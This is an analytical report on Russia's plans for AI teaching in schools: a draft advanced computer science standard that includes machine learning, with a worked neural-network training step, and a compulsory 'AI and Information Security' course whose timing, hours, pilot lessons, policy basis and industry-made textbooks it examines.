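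**Choosing a model.** The model has to predict a number, so this is a regression task. A straight line is a sensible first model because anyone can check it by hand. If the main dish matters a lot, a decision tree might work better, since it could split the days first by dish and then by attendance.

**Transforming.** Most models need numbers, so the pupil has to convert the days of the week. Numbering them from 1 to 5 is a mistake in a straight-line model, because it forces the model to predict the same change from Monday to Tuesday as from Thursday to Friday. The usual solution is a separate column for each day, with a 1 if the record is from that day and a 0 otherwise.

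**Displaying.** A graph of lunches against attendance may show something that can't be seen in the averages, for instance that most Fridays lie below the line. The pupil can then improve the model.

**Interpreting.** The slope of 0.75 means that the model predicts about 75 more lunches for every 100 more pupils in school. The same relationship may not hold in exam week or at a school with 2,000 pupils.

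In practice, people move back and forth between these stages. They usually look at graphs first, then transform the data, then fit the model, so a teacher who follows the draft's order strictly would make the work harder.

A more serious weakness is that the list has no separate stage for testing the model on new data. The pupil could fit the model to 48 of the 60 days and test its predictions on the other 12. Without such a test, nobody can tell whether the model has found a real pattern or only matched chance variation in the days it was fitted to. A good teacher will probably include this under interpretation, but the wording doesn't require it.

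### What PyTorch does, and what it leaves to the pupil

A library is code that other programmers have written for anyone to use in their own programs. For neural networks, Самылкина and colleagues name PyTorch and TensorFlow, which pupils can download from PyPI, a public store of packages for the programming language Python. Pupils can also download models already trained by other people, including from the website Hugging Face. Самылкина and colleagues suggest working in a tool such as Jupyter Notebook, where a pupil runs a few lines of code at a time and sees the result underneath.

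With these tools, the authors write, pupils have every opportunity to build intelligent systems "po obraztsu" (by following an example). This is a realistic aim for school, but "create" may then mean only that a pupil starts with a working program and changes the data or a few settings.

How much a pupil has to understand depends on the task. A program that uses a ready-made network to recognise objects in photographs may need only a dozen lines. The pupil loads the network, resizes the photo, adjusts its brightness values to the range the network requires, runs the network and reads the most likely label. The hard part is noticing mistakes. If the pupil forgets to adjust the brightness values, the program will usually still give a label, but it may be nonsense.

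Training a network in PyTorch takes more work. The pupil has to:

1. arrange the data in tables of numbers with the right dimensions;
2. decide how many inputs, units and layers the network has, and what its output means;
3. choose a loss function, which measures how wrong the output is;
4. choose a method for adjusting the weights and how far to move them at each step;
5. write a loop that repeats the adjustment many times;
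6. test the network on examples that it hasn't trained on.

PyTorch does the hardest mathematics, calculating how to adjust the weights, but it doesn't check whether the pupil's decisions make sense. For example, it adds each new set of adjustments to the previous ones unless the program clears them first. If a beginner leaves out the line that clears them, the network trains badly and no error message appears.

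Pupils therefore need to be fairly comfortable with Python before they start. The draft also requires advanced pupils to use specialised libraries, document their programs and work with data structures such as lists, dictionaries and trees, which helps them prepare.

The choice of libraries is slightly awkward for the ministry, because one stated purpose of the revision is to support Russia's technological sovereignty, and PyTorch began at Facebook (now Meta) and TensorFlow at Google. Both are free and open to anyone. The article names several Russian products for computer simulation but doesn't propose a Russian replacement for either library.

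### One training step by hand

A pupil can use PyTorch without ever seeing what happens when a network trains. If the network has only one unit, the training calculation is short enough to do on paper. This example is again an illustration, not a textbook exercise. The figures show three decimal places, but the calculation uses more, so working from the rounded numbers may change the last digit slightly.

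Suppose the unit has to recognise junk email. For each message, it receives the number of links and the number of words in capital letters. One message has two links and one word in capitals, and a person has marked it as junk. Its inputs are (2, 1). The target, the answer we want, is 1 because junk is coded as 1 and an ordinary message as 0.

The unit starts with a weight of 0.5 for links, a weight of −0.5 for capitals, and a bias of 0. The bias is a number the unit adds to its total whatever the inputs are.

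**Find the total.** The unit multiplies each input by its weight and adds the bias:

z = 0.5 × 2 + (−0.5) × 1 + 0 = 0.5

**Turn it into an output.** The total could be any number, but we want something between 0 and 1 that we can read as a probability. The sigmoid function does this:

output = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) = 0.622

The unit therefore gives the message a 62% chance of being junk. This is above 50%, as it should be, but not by much.

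**Measure the error.** A common loss function for yes-or-no questions is cross-entropy. When the target is 1, it is minus the natural logarithm of the output:

loss = −ln(output) = 0.474

The loss would be 0 if the output were exactly 1, and it grows without limit as the output approaches 0. A confident wrong answer therefore produces a far larger loss than a hesitant one. When the target is 0, the formula becomes −ln(1 − output).

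**Find out which way to move.** We could try a small change and see what happens. If the weight for links rises from 0.5 to 0.51, the loss falls from 0.4741 to 0.4666, or by about 0.75 for each whole unit of weight. The exact rate of change is the gradient, and calculus gives it without trial and error. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is −1/output, and the derivative of the output with respect to z is output × (1 − output). Multiplying them gives output − 1, which is the output minus the target:

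0.622 − 1 = −0.378

To get the gradient for each weight, we multiply this by the matching input, which gives −0.378 × 2 = −0.755 for links and −0.378 × 1 = −0.378 for capitals. The bias doesn't depend on any input, so its gradient is −0.378.

**Take the step.** A negative gradient means that raising the number lowers the loss. We therefore subtract the gradient from each number, after multiplying it by the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. With a learning rate of 1:

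- weight for links: 0.5 + 0.755 = 1.255
- weight for capitals: −0.5 + 0.378 = −0.122
- bias: 0 + 0.378 = 0.378

The weight for links moves twice as far as the weight for capitals because the message had twice as many links.

**Check the result.** With the new numbers, the total for the same message is 2.765 and the output is 0.941.

| | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for links | 0.5 | 1.255 |
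| Weight for capitals | −0.5 | −0.122 |
| Bias | 0 | 0.378 |
| Output (target 1) | 0.622 | 0.941 |
| Loss | 0.474 | 0.061 |

A larger network trains in the same way, except that the program works out the gradients layer by layer, from the output back to the inputs. This process, called backpropagation, is the part that PyTorch automates.

### Why one example proves little

The unit now does very well on this example, but a unit that called every message junk would do just as well.

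Suppose a second message comes from a teacher and has no links and no words in capitals. Its inputs are (0, 0) and its target is 0. The training step on the first message made the unit worse at classifying this one. The unit's output for it rose from 0.5 to 0.593, so the unit now leans towards classifying it as junk, and the loss rose from 0.693 to 0.900.

We can take the next step with the teacher's message. Both inputs are 0, so the weights stay the same and only the bias changes, from 0.378 to −0.216. The output for this message falls to 0.446, which is below 0.5, so it is now correctly classified as not junk. The output for the junk message also falls, from 0.941 to 0.898, but that message is still clearly classified as junk. Training on thousands of messages involves many such compromises, usually with much smaller steps.

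Even a unit that gets both messages right may fail on the next one. The teacher might send a message with three links to homework sites, and the unit would classify it as junk with high confidence. This is why programmers keep some examples out of the training and test the network on those. A class that does the calculation by hand could learn this in one lesson, which would help pupils avoid being too impressed by a program that works in a demonstration.

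### How the rest of the course could help

Some of the draft's requirements in the programming part of the course would also prepare pupils for neural networks. The most useful is probably processing images with filters. A filter slides a small set of numbers across an image, multiplies them by the brightness of the pixels underneath, and adds the results.

For example, a row of six pixels might have the brightness values 10, 10, 10, 200, 200 and 200. With the filter (−1, 0, 1), each result is the pixel on the right minus the pixel on the left. The four results are 0, 190, 190 and 0. The large values mark an edge, where dark turns to light.

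Many networks that recognise images use the same operation, but with numbers found by training rather than chosen by the pupil. A teacher who covers filters first could therefore explain image recognition with little extra theory. The draft also includes the basics of parallel computing, such as processor cores, specialised chips and clusters of computers, which help to explain why training a large network costs so much.

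The course has a lot of other new material. Самылкина and colleagues describe the advanced level's general approach as broadening and deepening the topics. Pupils will have to configure and repair network connections, use digital certificates, build a simple web application with a server and a database, make three-dimensional models, edit sound and video, and publish their programs online. All this has to fit into the existing four hours a week.

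The authors cut several topics from the basic level to save time but name no comparable cuts for the advanced level. Some of the additions need little teaching, and the authors say the material on operating systems is meant to prepare pupils for later work and not for testing. Still, the list is so long that many classes will probably treat machine learning briefly unless the federal programme reserves time for it.

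### Are AI agents in the curriculum?

According to Life.ru's August report, pupils will study AI agents. An agent asked to plan a class trip, for instance, might look up museum opening hours, check train times, and search again if the first train arrives too late.

The draft outcomes that Самылкина and colleagues describe do not include AI agents. The article uses "agent" only in a different sense, for agent-based simulation, which is also part of the basic level. In such a simulation, a pupil might create 500 simulated people who need no AI and each follow a few simple rules, such as walking towards the nearest exit, and see where a crowd forms.

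The article's closest reference to AI agents is its remark that advanced pupils should be confident users of AI services, including those that automate work. A pupil could also turn a chatbot project into a simple agent by letting the chatbot call a calculator or a search engine. Both are compatible with the draft, but it requires neither.

The federal programme could still include AI agents. As reported by Агентство «Москва», the ministry's announcement of the October draft mentions new computer science content at both levels but not AI agents. The omission is weak evidence, because the announcement covers nine subjects in a few sentences. The only source for the topic so far is one report of a press release. The term may come from the programme or the future textbook, or the minister's press service may have added it because it is fashionable.

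### The trial in Moscow classes

It is uncertain whether ordinary advanced classes can meet these requirements. Самылкина and colleagues say that during the 2025/26 school year they monitored how accessible the new outcomes were to pupils from Moscow schools in two city projects, "IT-vertical" and "IT-class". The lessons took place at the Institute of Mathematics and Informatics of Moscow Pedagogical State University.

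The article gives no numerical results and has no comparison group. It doesn't report how many pupils took part, what tasks they did, how many succeeded or how long it took them. The authors conclude from their work with specialised classes that advanced pupils can build prototypes of intelligent systems. This is plausible, since keen sixteen-year-olds with good teachers have been building chatbots and image classifiers for years. But pupils in a specialised IT class who have lessons at a university are not a good guide to what an advanced group in a small town can do.

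The timing also limits what the trial could have shown. The draft standard was public by 8 January 2026, about four months into the school year, and the journal received the article three weeks later. The drafters therefore can't have had a full year of results when they wrote the outcomes, though the monitoring may have influenced later corrections.

The authors were not independent of the plan either, since they helped write the changes the article defends. The ministry funded the research as part of a project on technological literacy in science subjects. Samylkina is a professor at the university that hosted the lessons, and Volynchuk heads the centre for mathematics and science education at Kostenko's institute. The authors declared no conflict of interest.

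Their judgement of what pupils can manage needs independent support. The simplest test would be to give the same project to advanced classes in several regions, with their usual teachers and equipment, and publish how many pupils complete it.

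## Will there also be a compulsory AI course?

There will probably be a compulsory AI course. The ministry plans to make "Artificial Intelligence and Information Security" compulsory for grades 5–11 in every school, and the best-supported starting date is 1 September 2027. The course is extracurricular, so it won't become a subject in the standard, and pupils probably won't get marks for it. But it may take more of their time than basic computer science does.

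### A proposal from a teacher in Tver

The ministry doesn't seem to have been planning such a course at the start of August. On 2 August, four days before Kravtsov ruled out a separate compulsory subject, Российская газета published the ministry's list of nine recommended kinds of extracurricular course. The list includes financial literacy, career guidance, history and initial military training, but nothing on AI.

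The plan became public on 21 August, when Kravtsov was in Tver for one of the conferences that Russian teachers hold before each school year. Alexei Morozov, who teaches computer science at the city's Gymnasium No. 12, proposed a course for pupils on the basics of using AI, and the minister backed the idea, according to Парламентская газета. The ministry announced the course by name the same day. Its press service said it "planned" to introduce the course in all schools from the second quarter, which starts in November, as quoted in RT's *Кравцов поддержал идею ввести в школах программу по изучению технологий ИИ* (2026).

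It is hard to tell how spontaneous this was. Within hours, the ministry had a title and a starting date, and it had added information security, which doesn't appear in the reported version of Morozov's proposal. Officials may therefore have already been working on the idea and used the conference to announce it. Or the minister may have agreed on the spot and left the details for later, which would help explain why the date then moved.

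On 4 September the ministry approved a new set of recommendations on extracurricular activities, РИА Новости reported. This time the list included the AI course, according to Парламентская газета.

### November, January or September?

On 9 October Kravtsov gave a much later date. He told Digital Innopolis Days, a technology forum in Tatarstan, that schools would start a trial in the second quarter and that the course would become compulsory for everyone in grades 5–11 the following September. The business press immediately repeated the word "compulsory", as in the Ведомости headline *Кравцов сообщил о введении обязательного курса по ИИ для 5-11 классов* (2026). The trade site SecurityLab compared the new date with the August plan in *ИИ и кибербезопасность станут обязательными для российских школьников* (2026) and concluded that the ministry had delayed the general launch by almost a school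 year.

A day later the ministry's press service gave a third date, telling RIA Novosti that pilot schools would start in the second quarter and that the ministry planned to cover all schools from January 2027.

| Date of statement | Who made it | When all schools start |
|---|---|---|
| 21 August | ministry press service | November 2026 |
| 9 October | Kravtsov | September 2027 |
| 10 October | ministry press service | January 2027 |
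| 11 November | Kravtsov | 1 September 2027 |

On 12 November, a newspaper in the Arkhangelsk region, in Russia's far north, was still reporting that the course would become compulsory for every school in January (Правда Севера's *Школьников Поморья учат безопасному общению с искусственным интеллектом*, 2026). The newspaper was repeating what the ministry had told the national press in October.

The ministry's October wording was also weaker than the headlines. РИА Новости reported in its headline that the course would become compulsory in January, but the press service, in the passage quoted in the article, said only that the course would cover all schools from then. The article adds separately, without giving a date, that the course will become compulsory. The ministry may have meant that every school would start the course in January and that attendance would become compulsory in September.

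Later reports don't fit that reading. When the trial began on 11 November, Учительская газета reported that the ministry planned to bring the course to all schools from the next school year, with no intermediate step in January. Ведомости gave the date as 1 September 2027.

September is therefore the better-supported date. The minister gave it twice, the second time a month after the press service had mentioned January. Vesti.ru was still reporting a January start on 19 October, but by 7 December it was reporting that compulsory study would begin in the next school year. It's unclear whether the ministry formally withdrew the January date, so a head teacher who planned for it in October could reasonably ask the regional authorities before changing anything.

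The ministry hasn't publicly explained the delay. The most likely reason is that the course wasn't ready. The August plan left schools about ten weeks to prepare lessons for seven grades. After the trial started, developers were still working on a textbook and a platform where pupils could use AI safely in practical lessons, according to Башинформ's *Уфа запустила пилотный курс по ИИ для школьников* (2026). Teacher training was also still under way.

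### What does "compulsory" mean?

Officials have used the word "compulsory" without defining it. It could mean that schools must offer the course, that pupils must attend it, or that pupils must pass it.

Schools will almost certainly have to offer the course in practice, but the legal basis for requiring it is weak. Парламентская газета described the courses on the September list as obligatory for schools. But the document is a set of recommendations, which normally leave the choice to schools. When the ministry published the August list, it said that schools would make the final decision about courses and their hours, Учительская газета reported. Still, few head teachers are likely to refuse a course that the minister has promised for every school.

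Pupils will probably have to attend. In October, Kravtsov reportedly said the course would be compulsory for all pupils in grades 5–11, which goes further than requiring schools to provide it. The press service added that it would be added to the timetable in the same way as "Conversations about Important Things", a weekly class on civic and patriotic themes that schools have held since 2022.

That comparison is the best guide to what the ministry intends. "Conversations" is an extracurricular class, but it has a fixed weekly hour and schools expect everyone to attend. Some families have kept their children out of it, and some schools have pressured them, so it's not fully clear from the comparison what would happen to a pupil who stays at home. Vladimir Mezhenny, the head of one school in the AI trial, said only that the school was aiming for "maximum coverage" of its pupils, which suggests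 that attendance wasn't automatic.

The course is unlikely to be marked. No official has mentioned marks or an exam for it, and schools don't normally grade extracurricular courses. Without subject outcomes, teachers would also have no official standard to mark against.

Inconsistent terms make this harder to follow. Татар-информ's *В школах России появится модуль «ИИ и информационная безопасность»* (2026) called the course a "module". INFOX.ru's *В школах для 5–11-х классов появится внеурочный курс по ИИ* (2026) noted that the ministry's announcement on 9 October described an extracurricular course and didn't call it a compulsory subject. But according to the photo caption in the same article, Kravtsov said the new subject would be compulsory. On 20 November, Kravtsov told Vesti.ru that schools were trying out a "separate subject".

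As of early December, there is no sign of a ministry order adding the course to the federal programme and setting its hours. Such an order would settle most of these questions.

### Does this contradict the August statement?

The course is consistent with Life.ru's report of that statement, in which Kravtsov ruled out a separate compulsory *subject*, but not with Парламентская газета's, in which he ruled out compulsory *lessons*.

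A weekly timetabled hour on AI that every pupil has to attend is compulsory in the ordinary sense of the word. A parent who read the August article and then finds the course in their child's timetable in September 2027 could reasonably think the ministry had changed its mind.

The ministry probably changed its mind. The course was missing from the list of 2 August but included in the one approved on 4 September, and the public announcement came 15 days after the denial. This fits a quick change of policy better than careful wording on 6 August to leave room for an existing plan. Kravtsov's later use of "separate subject" also suggests that he doesn't think the legal distinction matters much.

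The ministry didn't have to change the standard, so it could go from a teacher's suggestion to lessons in under twelve weeks.

### What pupils will learn

No grade-by-grade programme for the new course seems to be public. SecurityLab noted on 9 October that the ministry had not disclosed the content for each grade or the number of hours, and later descriptions have come mostly from officials' summaries.

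The fullest description of the course comes from Maxim Kostenko, whose institute works on the content of the school curriculum, in Regions.ru's *Чему научат на курсе по ИИ и информационной безопасности* (2026). Pupils will learn how neural networks developed, what Russian researchers have achieved, and how people use AI in medicine, science and industry. They will also study the law and ethics of AI, and learn to protect their personal data and recognise deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of real people.

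The ministry told РИА Новости that a large part of the course is about online fraud, including fraud that uses AI. For example, a pupil might get a voice message that sounds exactly like her grandmother asking for money. She can't rely on recognising the voice, because a program can copy it from a short recording. A useful lesson could teach her to call her grandmother back on the number she already has. A lesson on personal data could start with a pupil who pastes the whole class's names and phone numbers into a chatbot to make a contact list.

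Pupils should also learn to judge a chatbot's answers critically, which may be the skill they need most. Artyom Lapyshov, a computer science teacher in Balakovo, told Российская газета that children pick up neural networks easily but often don't look at the results critically enough. He is one teacher, chosen by a government newspaper, but his description is plausible.

The course should also explain some of how AI works. Valentin Klimov, who heads an institute of cybernetics at the Moscow university MEPhI, told Vesti.ru that pupils would get practical examples and learn what neural networks are and how they answer questions. He gave search engines, recommendations, voice assistants and robot vacuum cleaners as everyday examples. It's unclear how far the course will go beyond these, and nothing in the descriptions suggests that pupils will write programs or train a model.

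The best available guess about the order of topics comes from the 2024 extracurricular course on AI. Правда Севера wrote that the new course combines computer science, programming and information technology, and develops digital literacy and the ability to navigate the digital environment freely. Almost the same phrases appear in the introduction to the older course, for instance in School No. 10's *Программа курса «Искусственный интеллект»*. Either the new course builds on the old one, or somebody in the region reused the old description.

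If the ministry has kept the older programme's order, the technical part won't begin until grade 7. But that programme stops at grade 9, and its published outline gives far less weight to fraud. The ministry is preparing one textbook for grades 5–9 and another for grades 10 and 11, so the senior classes will presumably have their own material.

Kostenko says the course is only an introduction for the rest of 2026/27, meant to prepare pupils for more detailed study later. The trial lessons may therefore be simpler than those schools teach from September.

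### How many hours?

The only figure so far is 34 hours a year, which Mezhenny told Правда Севера the course would get "in future". It comes from one head teacher, but it is believable because it equals one hour a week over a 34-week school year, the same as "Conversations about Important Things". Some schools have already taught AI courses of this length. In 2025 a school in the village of Rysevo approved a 34-hour optional course for grade 7, set out in Дмитриенко's *Рабочая программа факультативного курса «Искусственный интеллект»* (2025).

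The total would be large if every grade had 34 hours:

| Course | Grades | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 extracurricular AI course | 5–9 | 136 |
| Basic computer science | 7–11 | 170 |
| New AI and information security course, at 34 hours a year | 5–11 | 238 |

A pupil who took this course in all seven grades would spend 68 more hours on it than on basic computer science. The ministry could still assign fewer hours to the younger grades, as it did in the 2024 course.

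The AI course would also reach pupils whom the 2027 standard doesn't. Marat, the hypothetical pupil who finishes school under the old standard, would take it for an hour a week in grade 11. Dasha, who takes basic computer science under the new standard, would have 68 hours of computer science and 68 hours of the AI course over her two senior years. The AI course would make a bigger difference to pupils in grades 5–9, who otherwise learn little about AI in compulsory lessons. Ilya, who takes advanced computer science, may find much of it repetitive.

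Schools have to fit the extra hour within a limit of ten hours of extracurricular activities a week. A tenth-grader who took every kind of course on the August list at its maximum length would have about ten hours a week, including 35 hours of military training spread over the year. The AI course would bring the total to about eleven, so the school would have to cut something. But few pupils take the maximum of everything, and the minimum lengths leave plenty of room.

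### The trial and its first lesson

The trial began on 11 November, when Kravtsov gave an open lesson called "Artificial intelligence and how to communicate with it safely" at School No. 1448 in Moscow. Учительская газета reported that more than a thousand schools were taking part. On 20 November Kravtsov spoke of "thousands", and Ведомости used the same figure. The lower number is safer, but either way most Russian schools aren't taking part.

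Thirty of the schools are in the Arkhangelsk region, where the first lesson took place at Mezhenny's school, Gymnasium No. 25. According to Правда Севера, pupils watched an interactive video about AI in everyday life, including smart-home devices, self-service checkouts and cameras that recognise faces. They were also reminded that AI is only a tool and that a person always makes the final decision.

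Mezhenny said the course also covers using neural networks for schoolwork and in free time, with particular emphasis on helping children resist fraudsters and manipulation. The region's education minister, Yevgeny Melyokhin, stressed that children should rely on their own thinking first and try to solve problems themselves.

The newspaper reported that the lesson aroused great interest, which is likely for a first lesson with a new topic and a video but doesn't show that pupils learned anything. The reminder about the final decision also oversimplifies the technology in the video. A camera that recognises faces can open a door, or keep it shut, without anybody making a decision at that moment. A teacher could use this example to ask who is responsible when the camera makes a mistake.

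Two selective schools in Ufa, the capital of Bashkortostan, are trying out the course. Each lesson combines theory, interactive work and a competition, according to Башинформ. The first lesson covered the basics of AI and how to use it safely in daily life. Neither report describes an exercise in which pupils checked a chatbot's answer or examined a deepfake, though these may come later in the course.

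The trial is unlikely to decide whether the course goes ahead, because Kravtsov announced the September date a month before the first lesson. It can still help the ministry improve the lessons if teachers are free to report what doesn't work. The ministry has not said publicly how it will judge the results or whether it will publish them before September.

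## Who is behind the plan, and who supplies the teaching materials?

The ministry runs the plan, but the president and the government gave the reasons for it, and technology companies supply many of the materials. Sber, a majority state-owned bank that also develops AI, and Yandex both belong to the industry association behind the AI textbooks for grades 5–9. Yandex is also helping to write the state computer science textbook, and official guidance for teachers names both companies' chatbots as classroom tools.

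### What the policy documents ask of schools

Most of the high-level documents set national aims and leave the lessons to the ministry.

| Document | Date | What it asks for | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI strategy (decree no. 490) | October 2019 | faster development of AI in Russia | 2030 |
| Presidential instructions no. Pr-172 | January 2023 | more AI in university courses and retraining; nothing for schools | June 2023 |
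| Mathematics and science plan (order no. 3333-r) | November 2024 | better teaching, measured partly by advanced study | 2030 |
| Federal AI project in the "data economy" national project | current | includes the AI and information security course | September 2027 for all schools, according to the minister |
| Presidential instruction on rural teachers | November 2026 | proposals for mobile centres to help teachers with AI | none reported |

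President Vladimir Putin approved the strategy through the decree *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (2019). The strategy's stated purposes include more research and better access to information and computing power. It affects schools mostly indirectly. For instance, AI course programmes list it among the documents they are meant to serve.

The 2023 instructions came out of AI Journey, a conference that Ведомости describes as Sber's own. Putin approved the list, *Перечень поручений по итогам конференции «Путешествие в мир искусственного интеллекта»* (2023), two months after the November 2022 event. The education items are about the workforce. In one, Putin asks the government to rank universities by how well they train AI specialists, using graduates' pay in their first year as the main measure.

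The list repeatedly names the AI Alliance as the government's partner in making the policy. Leading Russian technology companies founded the association in November 2019, and its members include Sber, Yandex, the social media company VK and the oil company Gazprom Neft, according to an AI Alliance statement (2026). The list makes the prime minister and the Alliance's representative jointly responsible for several tasks. It also required the presidential administration to involve the Alliance in drafting changes to the national AI strategy. Putin signed the amended strategy in February 2024.

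The Alliance therefore had a formal role in national AI policy well before the ministry announced a course for every school, but that doesn't show that it asked for the course. None of the presidential instructions in the table requires such a course, and a teacher in Tver made the public proposal.

The federal AI project may fund the course. An earlier project of the same name, set out in *Паспорт федерального проекта «Искусственный интеллект»* (2020), belonged to the "Digital Economy" programme. The current one is part of the national project "Data Economy and Digital Transformation of the State", one of the government's large spending programmes. Правда Севера reports that the new course runs under this national project but doesn't give a budget for the course.

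Putin's most recent instructions are about teachers and teaching methods. In early November he told the ministry to prepare proposals for mobile "technoparks", which would help teachers in rural and very small schools use AI, virtual reality and other new equipment, according to Накануне.RU's *Путин поручил обучать сельских учителей ИИ* (2026). The ministry only has to produce proposals, so it may be a long time before a technopark reaches a village school.

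On 26 November, again at AI Journey, Putin called for a "didactics of the 21st century", a new account of what schools should teach, why and how. Рутковская (2026), in *Путин: взаимодействие человека с ИИ не должно приводить к угасанию интеллекта*, quotes him as saying working with machines should bring out people's talents and not dull their minds. In October he had backed a Russian AI model for education, as Монахова (2026) reported in *Владимир Путин поддержал создание российской нейросети для учебы*.

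### The 2024 plan rewards advanced study

Order 3333-r has the clearest consequences for schools, although its title doesn't mention AI. In Правительство Российской Федерации's *Распоряжение от 19 ноября 2024 г. № 3333-р* (2024), the government approved a plan to improve mathematics and science teaching by 2030. Federal bodies must report their progress to the education ministry by 1 February each year. They must carry out the plan within their annual federal budget allocations, so the order doesn't guarantee extra funding.

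Officials judge the plan partly by how much advanced study takes place. *Результаты реализации в 2025 году комплексного плана мероприятий* lists advanced study of mathematics, computer science, physics, chemistry and biology as the first indicator. Igor Dolzhenko, who wrote it, works at a regional institute for teacher development in Khanty-Mansiysk, in western Siberia, so his summary is a good guide to what regional officials think they have to deliver.

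This gives regions a reason to open more classes in advanced computer science, the course that covers machine learning. Самылкина and colleagues also say that schools should prefer the advanced course when planning their programmes for grades 7–9 and the senior classes.

But the 2027 standard works against this, since senior pupils will no longer have to take any advanced subjects. The indicator measures participation, which is easier to raise than quality. For example, a school could open an advanced group even if none of its teachers had ever trained a neural network.

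### Technological sovereignty

The documents and officials often justify AI teaching on grounds of "technological sovereignty", a country's ability to develop and run important technologies without depending on others. For example, a school that built its lessons around an American chatbot could no longer teach them if the company blocked users in Russia. At AI Journey, Putin warned against letting anyone switch off Russian technology "at the press of a button", according to a headline on the site that published Москва 24's *Путин поручил разработать для отечественной школы "дидактику XXI столетия"* (2026).

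The argument has two parts, one about people and one about products.

The first is that Russia needs specialists who can build its technology. Костенко's slides, *О методическом сопровождении реализации комплексного плана*, quote a statement from a February 2025 meeting of the presidential council on science and education that Russia has to be competitive in key technologies and so needs people who can devise original solutions, including for industries that are only now forming. Самылкина and colleagues make a similar case for computer science. They give the advanced course a leading role in training future scientists and engineers, and present the new subject outcomes as aligning the standard with the priorities of technological sovereignty.

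This is a reasonable argument for the advanced course, because the pupils who choose it are mostly preparing for computing degrees and some will later work on Russian AI systems. It is much weaker for the compulsory course. Yevgeny Melyokhin, the education minister of the Arkhangelsk region, told Правда Севера that the trial was an important step needed for the country's technological sovereignty. But teaching a fifth-grader to distrust a cloned voice makes the child safer from fraud without reducing Russia's dependence on foreign computer chips. The course may lead a few more pupils to choose advanced computer science, but the better reason for it is that children already use AI tools.

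The second part of the argument is that schools should use Russian products. The 2025 guide for teachers by Самылкина and Салахова requires domestic software for classroom demonstrations, including generative networks with servers in Russia. It names YandexGPT and Sber's GigaChat for text and code, and Sber's Kandinsky and Yandex's Shedevrum for images. It also has an appendix on Russian scientists' contributions to AI and suggests telling pupils about 1960s Soviet work on computer vision.

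There are practical reasons for the rule. OpenAI and Google have not officially offered their chatbots in Russia, so a teacher who relied on one would have to work around the restriction. Using servers in Russia also keeps what pupils type within the country. But for most lessons the rule limits the choice to two companies, both of which help supply the teaching materials.

It is also hard to apply consistently. *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (www1.ru, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Putin called for Russia to develop and train its most important models without regard to foreign algorithm libraries. Advanced pupils, however, will probably use the American libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow. These are sensible for teaching because they have good free documentation and the skills carry over to Russian models.

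### The AI Alliance's textbooks

The main published teaching materials are a series called "Introduction to Artificial Intelligence", with one book for grades 5 and 6, one for grades 7 and 8, and one for grade 9. Companies in the Alliance developed it with Prosveshchenie, a leading publisher of Russian school textbooks. The ministry added the series to the federal textbook list by order no. 973. The Alliance announced this on 18 February 2026 and called the series the first comprehensive school course on AI on the list.

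Each book comes with videos and interactive quizzes, and teachers get detailed lesson-planning guidance. Valeria Vorobyova, the Alliance's chief executive, says the books cover the advantages of AI, its limitations, and rules for safe and ethical use. Alexander Vedyakhin, who chairs the Alliance's supervisory board, says they teach children how the tools work and how to think critically about them. These aims suit the age group, but the descriptions come from the people promoting the books. It is also unclear from these statements how much technical content the books contain, for instance whether a seventh-grader works through an example of training a model or only reads that models are trained.

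Pupils use Russian generative neural networks to do practical tasks on a digital platform built for the project. The Alliance doesn't name the models in its announcement, but GigaChat and YandexGPT are the obvious candidates, since both developers are Alliance members.

According to the Alliance, the platform has no advertising, needs no registration and is completely safe for children of any age. The first two features are useful. Without registration, the platform has no named account to link a pupil's questions to, though she could still type her name and address into a prompt. The claim of complete safety is too strong. Filters can stop many unsuitable answers, but no developer can guarantee that a generative model will never produce one. Even a polite answer can be wrong, so pupils will probably see some mistakes.

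The Alliance had a listed textbook for grades 5–9 six months before the ministry announced the AI and information security course. Until then, no compulsory subject needed it, and schools that wanted to use the series had to find time for it. A compulsory course could turn a niche product into one that every school in the country needs. The simplest explanation for the timing is that an existing book made it easier for the ministry to promise a course quickly. The companies still stand to gain from the decision, whoever first suggested it.

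### Up to four books

Officials have mentioned several other textbooks since the summer, often without making clear which one they mean.

| Book | Grades | Who is developing it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Introduction to Artificial Intelligence" | 5–9 | AI Alliance companies and Prosveshchenie | on the federal list |
| AI textbook for the senior classes | 10–11 | not announced | in preparation |
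| Textbook for the AI and information security course | not announced | the ministry and leading IT companies | in preparation |
| State computer science textbook | not announced | Russian Academy of Sciences and Yandex | in preparation |

The second and third may be the same book. On 9 October Kravtsov said a textbook for grades 5–9 already existed and the ministry was preparing one for grades 10 and 11. On 11 November he said a textbook for the new course was being developed, according to Псковское агентство информации's *В России создадут новый учебник по ИИ* (2026). He may have meant the book for grades 10 and 11. But the existing series may also need a replacement or a supplement, because so much of the new course is about fraud and information security.

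Татар-информ's October report says the ministry will supply the senior book free to all *teachers*. That is far cheaper than giving every pupil a copy, and the report doesn't say who will pay for the pupils' copies.

### The state computer science textbook

The state computer science textbook matters most for ordinary lessons, because every pupil takes the subject from grade 7. Kravtsov listed its AI topics on 20 November in an interview reported by Кондратьева. Pupils should understand the mathematical basis of AI, how developers create language models (the systems behind chatbots), how to write prompts, and how AI agents work. The ministry will also include probability and logic.

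Kravtsov's list supports Life.ru's August report that AI agents will be in the curriculum, although he was describing a planned book and the draft outcomes still don't mention agents. The emphasis on mathematics is welcome because a language model produces text by calculating which words are likely to come next. Pupils who know some probability can understand why that text may sound confident even when it is false.

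Kravtsov named the two organisations developing the book but didn't name individual authors, give a publication date or say which grades it is for. For schools to have it by September 2027, it must be written, reviewed, listed and printed in about nine months. The Academy and Yandex may well miss that date, at least for some grades.

The minister hasn't said whether the book will replace other computer science textbooks. It probably will in time. Kostenko's slides list "unified textbooks", the revised standards and federal programmes among the steps towards a "single educational space". Senior classes have used a single state history textbook since September 2023, so there is a precedent.

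A sudden switch in every grade is less likely, because the federal list gives each book a last date of use. The 2024/25 list allowed schools to use the basic computer science textbook by Lyudmila Bosova and Anna Bosova until April 2027 in grades 7–9 and until September 2030 in grades 10 and 11. If those dates still hold, some senior pupils could keep using a book that predates the new standard for three years after the standard takes effect.

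The computer science textbook differs from the other unified textbooks because the Academy of Sciences is working on it with Yandex, a company that sells products in the field. For mathematics and the natural sciences, the ministry's partners are the Academy, Moscow State University and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, according to deputy minister Olga Koludarova's slides, *О комплексном плане повышения качества математического и естественно-научного образования*.

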